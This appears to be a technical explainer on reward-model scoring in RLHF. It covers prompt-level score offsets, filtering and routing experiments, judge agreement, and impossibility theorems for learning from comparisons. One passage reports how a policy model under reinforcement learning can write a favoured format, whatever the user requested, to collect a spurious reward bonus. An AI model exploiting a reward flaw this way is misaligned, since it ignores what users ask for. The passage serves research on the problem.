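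In a second experiment, the researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset, and tested them on the original HelpSteer pool. The correct-mean model beat ordinary Bradley–Terry training by 0.180 points, but the mean ratings explain only part of this. It beat the omitted-mean model by just 0.060, which leaves a 0.120 lead for the omitted-mean model over Bradley–Terry, although both had free offsets. The omitted-mean model learned from the sizes of the rating gaps and used different training settings, and either could explain that lead. The researchers later lost the omitted-mean models' weights. When they trained new ones, the correct-mean model's advantage over them was 0.042.

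### Removing the offsets made selection worse

These results suggest an easy repair for existing reward models. If their offsets are arbitrary, subtracting each prompt's average score should remove the arbitrary part. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this too. Two small language models wrote six reference answers each to every prompt, and the researchers subtracted the mean score of these twelve answers from the scores of the answers in the pool. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but it lowered the quality of the selection for all six reward models:

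| Reward model | Trained on | Kept answers replaced | Rating of those added | Rating of those removed | Change in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | comparisons | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | comparisons | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B | comparisons | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| URM-8B | ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
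| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

The last column is the share of answers replaced times the difference in rating. For the first model, this is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33.

Three of these models learned from ratings, which do penalise a wrong level, so it isn't surprising that their levels were useful. The other three learned from comparisons and lost more on average.

Subtracting the mean made the selection worse whether the researchers kept 10% of the answers or 70%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as judges, the losses were 0.10 and 0.22 points. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions, the share of kept answers that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. The evidence from news summaries was weaker, with a clear loss for four of the six. Subtracting only a fraction of the mean didn't help either. When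 the researchers used half the HelpSteer prompts to choose the fraction, the best value was almost always zero.

Subtracting the mean does harm because it removes real differences in quality along with the arbitrary offset. Suppose both answers to an easy prompt deserve a 4, and so do the reference answers. After the subtraction, both answers score 0. The answers to a hard prompt deserve 2 and 1, and the reference answers deserve 1, so the better answer scores 1 after the subtraction. A filter would then rank an answer worth 2 above two answers worth 4. In the HelpSteer pool, the subtraction moved 28 to 91 places in the selection to the third of prompts with the worst answers. Even a reward model with perfect levels would have this problem. The experiment therefore shows that the raw levels contained more useful information than noise, but not that they were accurate.

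### How a free offset can carry information

Because a network uses the same weights for every prompt, what it learns from differences within prompts can carry over to differences between them.

For example, a reward model trained on pairs in which only one answer contains a factual error might learn to subtract 2 points per error. If both answers to a hard prompt contain two errors, both lose 4 points. Comparing these two answers can't show whether that penalty is right, but the penalty correctly places them below error-free answers to an easier prompt.

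Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, suggest two explanations of this kind, both of which they describe as speculation. Reward-model datasets have many prompts with few answers each, which may push the network towards a single scale. Some answers, such as refusals, may also lose regardless of the prompt.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide more direct evidence that the levels track quality. They split each HelpSteer prompt's four answers into two halves and compared a reward model's mean score for one half with the mean human rating of the other. The correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.31 across the six models. The human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the models' scores came fairly close to predicting the other half's ratings as well as human ratings did.

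But comparison training doesn't guarantee that the network will generalise usefully. On HelpSteer2, reward models scored answers to longer prompts up to 0.39 standard deviations lower, although people rated those answers about as highly as the others.

### Scores vary between prompts more than ratings do

Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores on HelpSteer2, but essentially none of the variation in human ratings. On HelpSteer, they accounted for 45% to 65% of the variation in the scores of 18 reward models and judges, compared with 26% of the variation in human ratings. Noise from individual annotators obscures some real differences between prompts. Correcting for it raises the 26% to between 32% and 55%, depending on how reliable the annotators were.

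The excess looks like a result of the free offset, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski warn against judging reward models by it. Cubing every score, for example, changes these percentages without changing which answers a filter keeps. They also replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." and scored the answers again. Scores still clustered by the original prompt, presumably because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. But the correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean human rating, which had been between 0.40 and 0.58, fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The part of a prompt's mean score that tracks human ratings therefore depends on how the answers relate to the prompt, while much of the clustering doesn't.

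### Thresholds that don't transfer

When scores drift, a fixed threshold can accept a different share of answers, whereas a filter that keeps the top 30% always keeps 30%. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds that accepted 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer. The same thresholds accepted 26% to 35% in the other half, but for five of the six models they accepted 46% to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2.

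A higher acceptance rate could mean that the HelpSteer2 answers are better. The share of accepted answers with ratings below 2 is more informative. With a threshold set to limit that share, the share rose by less than five percentage points for four of the models, but for DPA-Mistral-7B it rose from 0.4% to 8.0% in one test. The two datasets used different annotators and rating procedures, so we can't tell how much of this change came from the reward model.

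### Does better selection make a better model?

A developer wants a better model after training, and the ratings of the kept answers are only a stand-in for that. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered training data twice, once by raw score and once after subtracting prompt means. Only 30% of the answers in either selection were in both. When they used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each selection, they found no difference between the results.

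This doesn't show that selection is unimportant, but the benefit of selecting higher-rated answers remains unproven. Both trained models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons against the untrained one, so the training had barely any measurable effect. The language models that judged the comparisons often changed their verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. The main results also rest on only 378 prompts with one rating per answer, and the two other pools changed the topic, the source of the answers and the measure of quality at once.

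### Routing by expected reward

Routing depends less on the offsets than filtering does, because many routers compare models on the same prompt. Hasanaliyev and colleagues wanted to predict how well a language model would answer a prompt before it wrote anything. They had five language models each write 32 answers to 4,000 prompts covering chat, instructions, mathematics and code. They averaged the reward model's scores for each model's answers to each prompt, then fitted a linear formula that predicts this average from a numerical summary of the prompt.

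On prompts held back for testing, the formula explained 46% to 59% of the variation with one reward model and 22% to 45% with two others. It usually did worse within single categories, although with one reward model it did better on code than overall. In a few cases it did worse than guessing the category's average.

A prompt's average reward includes its offset, so the offsets must follow a fairly regular pattern for the averages to be predictable. But that pattern need not reflect quality. If a reward model added 10 to the score of every answer to a mathematics prompt, its average rewards would be even easier to predict.

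The researchers then built a router that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted reward, minus a penalty for computing cost. The router achieved better trade-offs between reward and cost than using a single model or choosing at random. With two of the three reward models, it also beat a rule that used each prompt's known category to pick the best model for that category.

The router works whatever the offsets are. Suppose a small and a large model have expected rewards of 1 and 2 on a prompt, and the charges are 0.08 and 0.70. After subtracting the charges, the small model scores 0.92 and the large model 1.30. Adding 50 to both rewards leaves the large model ahead by the same 0.38. Offsets also don't affect the differences between the models' predicted rewards if all the formulas are fitted to the same prompts with the same settings. Fitting a linear formula to rewards with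 offsets gives the formula for the rewards plus a formula for the offsets. The offset formula is identical for every model, so it cancels when one prediction is subtracted from another.

A cascade, which Hasanaliyev and colleagues mention as an alternative, does depend on the offset. It tries models in turn until one gives an acceptable answer. If the pass mark is 1.5 and the small model's answer scores 1, the request goes to the large model. With the extra 50 points, the same answer would pass.

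### When the offset attaches to a format

An offset cancels in reinforcement learning only if it is the same for every answer to the prompt. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how this condition can fail. Suppose every prompt asking for a technical article comes with two technical articles, and every prompt asking for an advertisement with two advertisements. The format never varies within a pair, so the reward model could add 5 points to every technical article without changing its training loss.

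During reinforcement learning, however, the language model can write a technical article when a user asks for an advertisement, and receive the extra 5 points. The bonus then differs between answers to the same prompt, so it no longer cancels. Wang and colleagues say they noticed the problem in industrial products, where trained models favoured particular formats whatever the user requested.

In one example, the prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and an ordinary reward model scored a technical article slightly higher (−3.01) than an advertisement (−3.15). The bias isn't consistent, because the same model ranked the technical article last of five when the prompt asked for a journal entry about the stars.

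Their remedy adds a second output to the reward model, $C(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. A penalty pulls the scores of both answers towards it:

$$\big(r(x,y_w) - C(x)\big)^2 + \big(r(x,y_l) - C(x)\big)^2$$

They then subtract $C(x)$ from the scores before reinforcement learning. Neither step determines the level of a prompt's scores. Adding the same number to $C(x)$ and both scores leaves the penalty unchanged, and subtracting $C(x)$ doesn't change which answer to that prompt scores highest. Any improvement must come from side effects, such as smaller gaps, levels that are easier to predict from the prompt, or less noisy updates.

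A Llama-2-7B model trained with the remedy scored 31.6 on a reading test, up from 29.5 with ordinary RLHF, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 3.09 to 2.98. A version that also corrected for length scored 3.67 on MT-Bench. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 90% to 74%, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can make the reward model less accurate. Collecting comparisons between different formats for the same prompt would address the cause more directly, because the bonus would then affect the training loss.

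### Judges that agree overall but choose badly

A scorer can also have the opposite weakness, with useful score levels but poor rankings of answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, which many developers would accept. But choosing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones.

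The overall correlation of 0.47 combines agreement about which prompts had better answers with agreement about which answers to the same prompt were better. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27, so agreement within prompts contributed about 0.06 of the overall correlation, and agreement between prompts contributed the rest. A judge that gave 80 to every answer to an easy prompt and 40 to every answer to a hard one could have a high overall correlation and still be useless for choosing between answers to the same prompt.

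Easy test cases can hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, but the judge got no better at telling the original four answers apart. In a smaller test on 500 prompts, four other language models and a newer version of GPT-5 also had higher correlations overall than within prompts.

Landesberg considers overall agreement a reasonable measure for ranking models across many prompts, but not for best-of-$n$. Filtering a pool depends on agreement both across prompts and within them, since a filter has to choose between prompts as well as between answers.

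Some of the lost information was recoverable. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which answer was better reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which inflated both shares. In a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

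## Can comparisons say which improvements matter most?

To choose between two trained models, a developer has to weigh improvements on some prompts against improvements on others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, which is worth 100 to the developer. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, which is worth 0.2 on each. B wins two of the three prompt-by-prompt comparisons, even though its improvements are worth only 0.4 in total.

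A model that combined A's medical answer with B's other two answers would be better than either, and we could find it just by knowing how the answers to each prompt rank. Training can't always produce such a model, because the same weights generate the answers to every prompt. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) sets this problem aside by analysing one prompt at a time, which assumes that a network can reach the best answer probabilities for every prompt at once. The paper notes that this assumption is common and that the derivation of DPO also relies on it.

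### Two evaluators who give identical labels

Whitfill and Slocum's Theorem 4.1 concerns algorithms that learn only from error-free comparisons between answers to the same prompt. It states that no such algorithm can return the developer's favourite model for every set of feasible models and every preference the developer might have, however many comparisons it uses. The theorem involves only one person's preferences, so the result does not depend on disagreement between people.

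For the proof, suppose training can produce only two models, which differ on two prompts. The first model has the better answer to prompt 1, and the second has the better answer to prompt 2. One evaluator values the improvement on prompt 1 at 100 and the improvement on prompt 2 at 0.2, and so prefers the first model. Another evaluator has these values reversed and prefers the second model. Both agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they produce identical datasets. A deterministic algorithm must therefore return the same model for both evaluators, which is the wrong model for one of them. A randomized algorithm would still return the wrong model at least half the time for one of them.

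The two evaluators in the proof also agree about gambles between answers to the same prompt. Asking about such gambles would reveal the relative sizes of the gaps in reward between answers to each prompt, but it wouldn't distinguish the evaluators. To distinguish them, we would have to ask them to choose between an improvement on one prompt and an improvement on the other.

Choosing a model resembles choosing a gamble, because the developer doesn't know which prompt a user will send next. Whitfill and Slocum therefore use a result from economics about gambles whose outcome depends on the state of the world to show when a developer's preferences between models amount to maximising a total of expected rewards over prompts. They treat each prompt as a state and a model as a gamble whose outcome in each state is an answer to that prompt. Economists usually also assume that an outcome is worth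 the same in every state. For language models, this would mean that an answer is worth the same whatever the question was, so Whitfill and Slocum leave this assumption out.

### The missing quantity is a common scale

Whitfill and Slocum's Theorem A.2 identifies what a developer needs to know. Two reward functions rank all possible models in the same order if and only if

$$r^{(1)}(x,y) = a\, r^{(2)}(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

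The offset $b(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt, but the scale factor $a$ has to be the same for all prompts. We can see the difference by changing the rewards for the two models' answers to the medical prompt, which start at 100 for A and 0 for B:

| Change to the medical rewards | Total for A | Total for B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.4 | A |
| Add 50 to both | 150 | 50.4 | A |
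| Divide both by 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 | B |

All three rows are consistent with the same error-free comparisons. Adding 50 to the medical rewards doesn't change which model has the higher total, because both models answer the medical prompt and both totals rise by 50. Prompt offsets like this one were harmful in filtering because a developer can keep more answers from one prompt than from another. Dividing the medical rewards by 1,000 shrinks the medical improvement relative to the other two and does change which model has the higher total.

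These totals count each prompt once. If users sent the two style prompts 1,000 times as often as the medical one, B's improvements would be worth 400 and B would be the better model. A developer can measure how often users send each kind of prompt, but error-free comparisons contain no information about how much each improvement is worth.

### Does training make these trade-offs?

Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that training makes tradeoffs between prompts without any data on how it should make them.

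The figure doesn't establish that. Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. A higher loss at the end means only that the trained model ranks the pair differently from its label. Some labels will look wrong because people disagree. Whitfill and Slocum had several labellers judge the same small set of pairs, and the labellers agreed about 67% of the time. If labellers choose independently at that level of agreement, even a model that always predicted the more popular answer would contradict at least 21% of individual labels. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 72.1% of the time, which would put the minimum at 17%. Label noise could therefore account for most of the 27%, and poor generalisation for the rest. To demonstrate a trade-off, an experiment would have to show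 that training could have done better on those prompts by doing worse on others.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports the premise more directly. It explains why training a model to succeed in at least one of several attempts at a problem can make a single attempt less likely to succeed. Such training gives some prompts more weight than others. Because all prompts share the model's parameters, improving the answers to the heavily weighted prompts can worsen the answers to others.

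### Prompts as voters

Zhao and colleagues ask how much a developer can lose by relying on comparisons. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies for answering, such as replying directly, or checking each step and backtracking when something looks wrong. Later training teaches the model which strategy to use for which prompt. The model converts the prompt into an internal representation and picks a strategy based on it, so two prompts with the same representation get the same strategy, or the same random mixture of strategies.

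This is a simplification, but Zhao and colleagues cite some evidence for it, including findings that reasoning behaviour already exists in pretrained models and that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well. It also lets them use voting theory. Prompts are the voters, strategies are the candidates, and each prompt ranks the strategies by how good their answers to it are. Prompts with the same representation form an electoral district and must share a winner.

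Their Example 3.2 has three prompts, three strategies and a model that cannot tell the prompts apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. The example allows a range of utilities, and these are one possible choice:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

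Here, a strategy's Borda count is the number of times it beats another strategy across all the prompts. A beats both of the others on the first two prompts, so its count is 4. C is never the best, but it is nearly the best every time and has the highest total reward. Standard reward-model training ranks options by their Borda count when it pools comparisons from people who disagree or from prompts that the model cannot distinguish, so it would choose A.

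A different voting rule might choose C, but no rule can be right in every case. If C were worth 0.1 on each prompt instead of 0.9, it would still come second on every prompt, so the comparisons would be the same. But its total would be only 0.3, and A would be the best strategy.

### How large the loss can be

Voting theorists measure such losses by distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility obtained}}$$

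A value of 1 means that nothing was lost. In the table above, choosing A when C was available gives a distortion of 2.7/2, or 1.35.

Theorem 3.3 of Zhao and colleagues states that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm that uses only comparisons, there is some utility function for which the distortion is at least of order $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of strategies. This is true even with unlimited, error-free comparisons of every pair of strategies on every prompt. The main condition is that prompts far outnumber both the strategies and the internal representations.

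The idea of the proof is easiest to follow for a model that cannot tell prompts apart. Suppose the model has 100 strategies and the prompts are divided into 10 equal groups. Strategy 1 is best on every prompt in group 1, strategy 2 on every prompt in group 2, and so on. The remaining strategies always follow in the same order. The algorithm uses these rankings to assign a probability to each strategy. The probabilities add up to one, so at least one of the first 10 strategies, say strategy 7, gets a probability of 10% or less.

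We now choose utilities that fit the rankings but suit the algorithm badly. On prompts in group 7, strategy 7 is worth almost 1 and the others almost nothing. On all other prompts, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the order. The trained model then gets at most

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019$$

on average, while always using strategy 7 would give $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$. The distortion is 5.7. For models that can tell some prompts apart, Zhao and colleagues prove that we can choose the groups so that every representation the model could learn still mixes them almost evenly. The same argument then applies to each representation.

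Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero is. If we add 1 to every utility in this example, the two averages become 1.109 and 1.019, and the distortion falls to 1.09, although the gap between the averages is unchanged. Zhao and colleagues rule out such shifts by requiring each prompt's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A factor of order $\sqrt{m}$ therefore applies to utilities measured from a particular zero, and comparisons cannot determine where that zero is.

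In Theorem 3.4, the algorithm has more information. Labellers now make mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry model, with utilities as the strengths, so a strategy's chance of winning a comparison is its utility divided by the sum of the two strategies' utilities. Unlimited comparisons reveal the ratio of any two utilities on the same prompt, but not their size, since utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same 90% choice rate as 0.009 and 0.001. The distortion can be even larger, of order $m$.

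With 100 strategies, we can use 100 groups of prompts, each with its own leading strategy that almost always wins. The trained model gives at least one of these leading strategies a probability of 1% or less. If that strategy is worth 1 on its own group and all other utilities are close to zero, the model's average utility is about 0.0001, when 0.01 was possible. The algorithm again lacks a common scale. The bound is larger than before only because Theorem 3.4 allows some prompts to matter far more than others, whereas Theorem 3.3 holds even when every prompt's utilities have the same sum.

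### A simulated annotator and backtracking

Zhao and colleagues suggest that this problem helps explain why RLHF has been poor at teaching models to reason. A model that backtracks, or stops to recheck or revise its work, uses extra words on easy problems but avoids errors on hard ones. That would make backtracking a compromise like strategy C. They also examined DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason, on ten problems and found that most of its backtracking served no purpose. They take this as a sign that models cannot tell in advance when backtracking will help.

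One experiment tested how an annotator would treat backtracking, using 50 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 50 from LiveBench, a mixed benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten answers to each question. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the annotator, then chose between two correct answers to the same question, one that backtracked and one that didn't. The main test paired the longest backtracking answer with the shortest direct one, and a second version paired the shortest of each kind. The annotator's instructions either closely followed those for InstructGPT's labellers or simply asked which answer was better.

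| Questions | Instructions | Chose direct answer (main test) | Chose direct answer (shortest of each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | InstructGPT-style | 78% | 72% |
| MATH | Minimal | 94% | 78% |
| LiveBench | InstructGPT-style | 52% | 56% |
| LiveBench | Minimal | 70% | 70% |

The annotator favoured direct answers in every row, but each dataset had at most 50 pairs, so 52% and 56% are too close to an even split to be strong evidence of a preference. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the annotator, direct answers won 72% to 78% of the time.

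These preferences may be reasonable, since the shorter and cleaner of two correct answers is often better. The difficulty arises when training combines such pairs with ones in which only the backtracking answer is correct, a kind of pair the test left out. Suppose backtracking lowers utility by 0.1 on 80% of questions by making the answer less readable, and raises it by 1 on the other 20% by turning a wrong answer into a right one. It then loses 80% of comparisons but raises average utility by $0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.12$. The experiment provides evidence for the small, frequent losses but doesn't measure the large, rare gains.

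Developers could tell annotators not to penalise backtracking, but Zhao and colleagues point out that this requires knowing in advance which strategies are valuable. They also suggest having annotators declare a tie unless one answer is much better. In the table with strategies A, B and C, if differences below 0.5 count as ties and each tie is worth half a win, the Borda counts become 3 for A, 1.5 for B and 4.5 for C, so the best strategy comes first. This works because the tie threshold adds information about the size of differences, but it helps only if a coarse distinction between "similar" and "much better" is enough for the task.

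### Can choice rates supply the missing sizes?

In Theorems 4.1 and 3.3, each comparison reveals only an order. If the chance that labellers make a mistake is a known logistic function of the gap in utility between the options, then how often they choose each option also reveals the size of the gap. With a gap of 0.2, measured in units of the labellers' noise, they choose the better option 55% of the time. With a gap of 100, they never err in practice. In the original example, a hundred judgements of each of the three pairs would be enough to show that A's one improvement outweighs B's two.

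*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves a general result of this kind for agents that act over a fixed number of steps. The method repeatedly compares a new sequence of actions with one fixed reference sequence, and uses the known curve to convert the win rate into a reward gap. It then passes this gap to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as if it were the reward. It collects new judgements only when the reward functions that fit the earlier answers give different gaps for the new sequence. With enough judgements, the agent's behaviour comes as close to optimal as we like. Measuring rewards relative to the reference sequence shifts them all by the same constant, so it doesn't change which behaviour is optimal.

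Gölz and colleagues make the same point using distortion, which is 1 if one person with fixed utilities compares every pair many times under the logistic model.

The guarantee can require many judgements when gaps are large. The number of judgements in Wang and colleagues' bound grows with the inverse square of the curve's lowest slope. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.0066 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, so doubling the range of rewards from 5 to 10 multiplies this inverse-square factor by about 20,000. Wang and colleagues suspect that a better analysis, using the slope near the gaps that actually occur, would reduce the number of judgements needed.

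A more basic condition is knowing the curve. The same choice rates can lead to different decisions under different curves, as in the coding agent's choice between a repair and a report. Wang and colleagues construct a case where testing the curve with three outcomes doesn't help, because a logistic curve and one made of straight lines both fit all three choice rates but lead to different decisions about a gamble.

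With enough outcomes, though, a developer could estimate the curve from the data. A worse problem for choosing between models is that the curve's unit may change from prompt to prompt. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements, each of which labellers would choose almost 100% of the time. One removes an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they would count as equally important.

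Comparisons can also rank improvements in the wrong order. Suppose two answers recommend different doses of a drug, and most labellers don't know which dose is safe, so they pick the safe answer only 55% of the time. If they pick the correctly spelt answer to another prompt 99% of the time, the fitted reward gaps are 0.2 for the dose and 4.6 for the spelling. A model trained to maximise this reward would correct the spelling if it could make only one of the two improvements.

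Comparisons can't separate how consistent labellers are on a prompt from how much its answers differ in reward. Theorem A.2 shows that the developer needs to know how the sizes of those differences compare across prompts. The positive results avoid the problem by assuming that labellers are equally consistent on every prompt.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes evidence for and against that assumption. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people choose more consistently when the options differ more, whether they are judging brightness, favourite colours or bets. So it's reasonable to expect noise in people's choices to carry some information about the strength of a preference. But this doesn't show that the same choice rate means the same difference in value for a joke as for a medical question.

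Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also stress that without assumptions about the noise, choices reveal nothing about preferences, not even which option a person prefers. For example, a person's feelings might fluctuate so that A seems better by 1 on 60% of occasions and B seems better by 2 on the other 40%. The person would usually choose A, although B is better by 0.2 on average. They cite a study of risky choices whose conclusion depended on the assumption about noise. The data favoured alternatives to expected utility theory if the noise was the same for every choice, but no alternative did better than expected utility if the noise could vary.

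Most datasets also have only one label per pair, so the choice rates have to come from pooling similar prompts. If a model cannot tell those prompts apart, the problem is much like learning from a crowd in which each person answers one question. Gölz and colleagues analyse that problem with utilities between 0 and 1, where $\beta$ measures the labellers' consistency. In the worst case, every method has a distortion of at least about $\beta/2$. If $\beta = 5$, people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 99.3% of the time, yet the worst-case distortion is still at least about 2.5. For standard RLHF with no limit on how far the model can move, the worst case is at most of order $\beta^2$, however many options there are. Logistic noise therefore prevents the loss from growing with the number of strategies as it does in Theorem 3.3, but some loss remains possible even with unlimited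 data.

### From the worst case to ordinary training

The impossibility theorems show that every algorithm does badly on some utility function, but not that such utility functions are common. In the proof of Theorem 3.3, we choose the utilities after seeing what the algorithm does, and we group the prompts so that the model can't represent any difference between those in the same group. In practice, prompts that need different strategies often look different. A medical question is easy to distinguish from a request for a poem, though an easy mathematics problem may be hard to distinguish from one with a trap in it. The theorem also doesn't specify the constant in front of $\sqrt{m}$, and nobody knows how many strategies a real model has.

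Counting wins works well when improvements are similar in size. Suppose the sizes follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few several times the average, and that size is unrelated to which model made the improvement. A model that wins on two prompts out of three then has the larger total improvement 75% of the time, and one that wins on 60 out of 100 has it about 98% of the time. The medical example is different because one improvement is worth 500 times as much as each of the others. Comparisons are most likely to mislead a developer when rare failures cause most of the harm, or when one model makes many small improvements and the other makes a few large ones.

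A real reward model also does more than count wins. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that standard RLHF relies on generalisation between comparisons to learn the strength of preferences, so a network can learn a larger penalty for factual errors than for clumsy wording if responses with factual errors lose more consistently. The sizes of these penalties may be good enough for many purposes, but the training loss doesn't show when they aren't.

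Many datasets now also record how strongly an annotator preferred the winner, information that the theorems assume is unavailable. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes the usual methods for using these grades, such as giving strong preferences more weight in the loss, as heuristics, and asks whether a strong preference should count two or three times as much as a weak one. It replaces these methods with a statistical model of ordered categories, which predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time on new data.

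It's less clear what the grades measure. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* used HelpSteer3, where annotators grade each preference from 1 to 3, to test whether stronger grades from some annotators predict another annotator's choice. The test suggests that the grades are relevant, but it can't show whether a higher grade reflects a larger gap in reward or only a gap that is larger relative to the noise. An annotator might grade a preference for corrected spelling as 3 because the choice was obvious, and a preference for a safer dose as 1 because that choice was less obvious.

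## What extra data would fix the zero point and the scale?

Some changes to the reward function don't affect comparisons, and an extra label resolves that ambiguity only if the change would affect the label. A grade for how much better one answer is than another can't fix the prompt offset, because adding 50 to both scores doesn't change the grade. Judging whether a single answer is acceptable can fix it, because an extra 50 points would make a bad answer acceptable.

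Choosing between two trained models requires a reward scale that is the same for every prompt, but it doesn't require a zero point. Setting a fixed pass mark requires both.

### Two thresholds fix the mean and the noise

An anchor is a judgement of one answer against a fixed standard, such as "acceptable or not". The standard acts as an extra item in the comparison graph, and labellers compare it with answers to every prompt. In a dataset of 10,000 prompts, the shared standard replaces 10,000 offsets with a single free number, the score we assign to the standard. If the Bradley–Terry model also describes these judgements, an answer that labellers accept 73.1% of the time scores 1 above the standard. Ordinary comparisons then determine the scores of the other answers to the same prompt.

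One standard is not enough if each answer has its own amount of noise. To tell means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 from means of 20 and 0 with standard deviations of 10, Fang and colleagues use a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and a higher one $\tau_2$. If labellers' impressions of an answer follow a bell curve with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$, the share that pass threshold $k$ is

$$q_k = \Phi\left(\frac{r - \tau_k}{s}\right)$$

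Running the normal curve backwards turns each share into a number $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, so that $r - \tau_1 = s z_1$ and $r - \tau_2 = s z_2$. Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates $r$:

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

Let the thresholds be 0 and 2. The better answer passes the lower threshold 97.7% of the time whether its mean is 2 or 20. It passes the higher threshold 50% of the time if its mean is 2 and 96.4% of the time if its mean is 20. The rates of 97.7% and 50% give $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $r = 2$. The rates of 97.7% and 96.4% give $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 1.8$, so $s = 10$ and $r = 20$.

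This proof uses no comparisons. Comparisons make the estimates more precise, but Fang and colleagues' error bound includes a term that shrinks only as the number of anchor labels grows. The thresholds also need to lie near the answers. If labellers passed the second answer at the higher threshold 97% of the time instead of 96.4%, the estimated mean would rise from 20 to about 34.

The values 0 and 2 are still our choice. Anchors fix scores relative to two standards, as freezing and boiling water fix a temperature scale, so the standards have to mean the same thing for every prompt. If labellers expect more of medical answers and set both thresholds 1 point higher for them, every medical score comes out 1 point too low. This error is another prompt offset, and neither the anchors nor the comparisons would reveal it.

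### Whose standard?

Preference datasets rarely include verdicts on single answers, so Fang and colleagues generated theirs by scoring every answer with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with one of two DeepSeek language models used as judges. They then subtracted the average score and set the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of the distribution. A "good" answer is therefore one that scored higher than most others in the dataset, regardless of how good the answers are overall.

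The new model's zero point therefore comes from the judge. If the judge is a reward model trained on comparisons, its training data didn't determine its prompt offsets, and the new model inherits whatever offsets the judge happens to have. Because each answer's two labels come from a single score, the fitted standard deviation of the noise may also largely measure how well the network can predict the judge, not how much people disagree.

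Fang and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs. The anchored versions ranked 78.4% to 82.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 73.2% for the same model without anchors and 71.7% for ordinary Bradley–Terry training. On a second benchmark, built from human preferences, two of the anchored versions scored lower than ordinary training (56.3% and 58.2%, compared with 59.3%). After training on HelpSteer3, the anchored versions did better on both benchmarks. In a test with a smaller model, using half the anchor labels gave nearly the same accuracy as using all of them.

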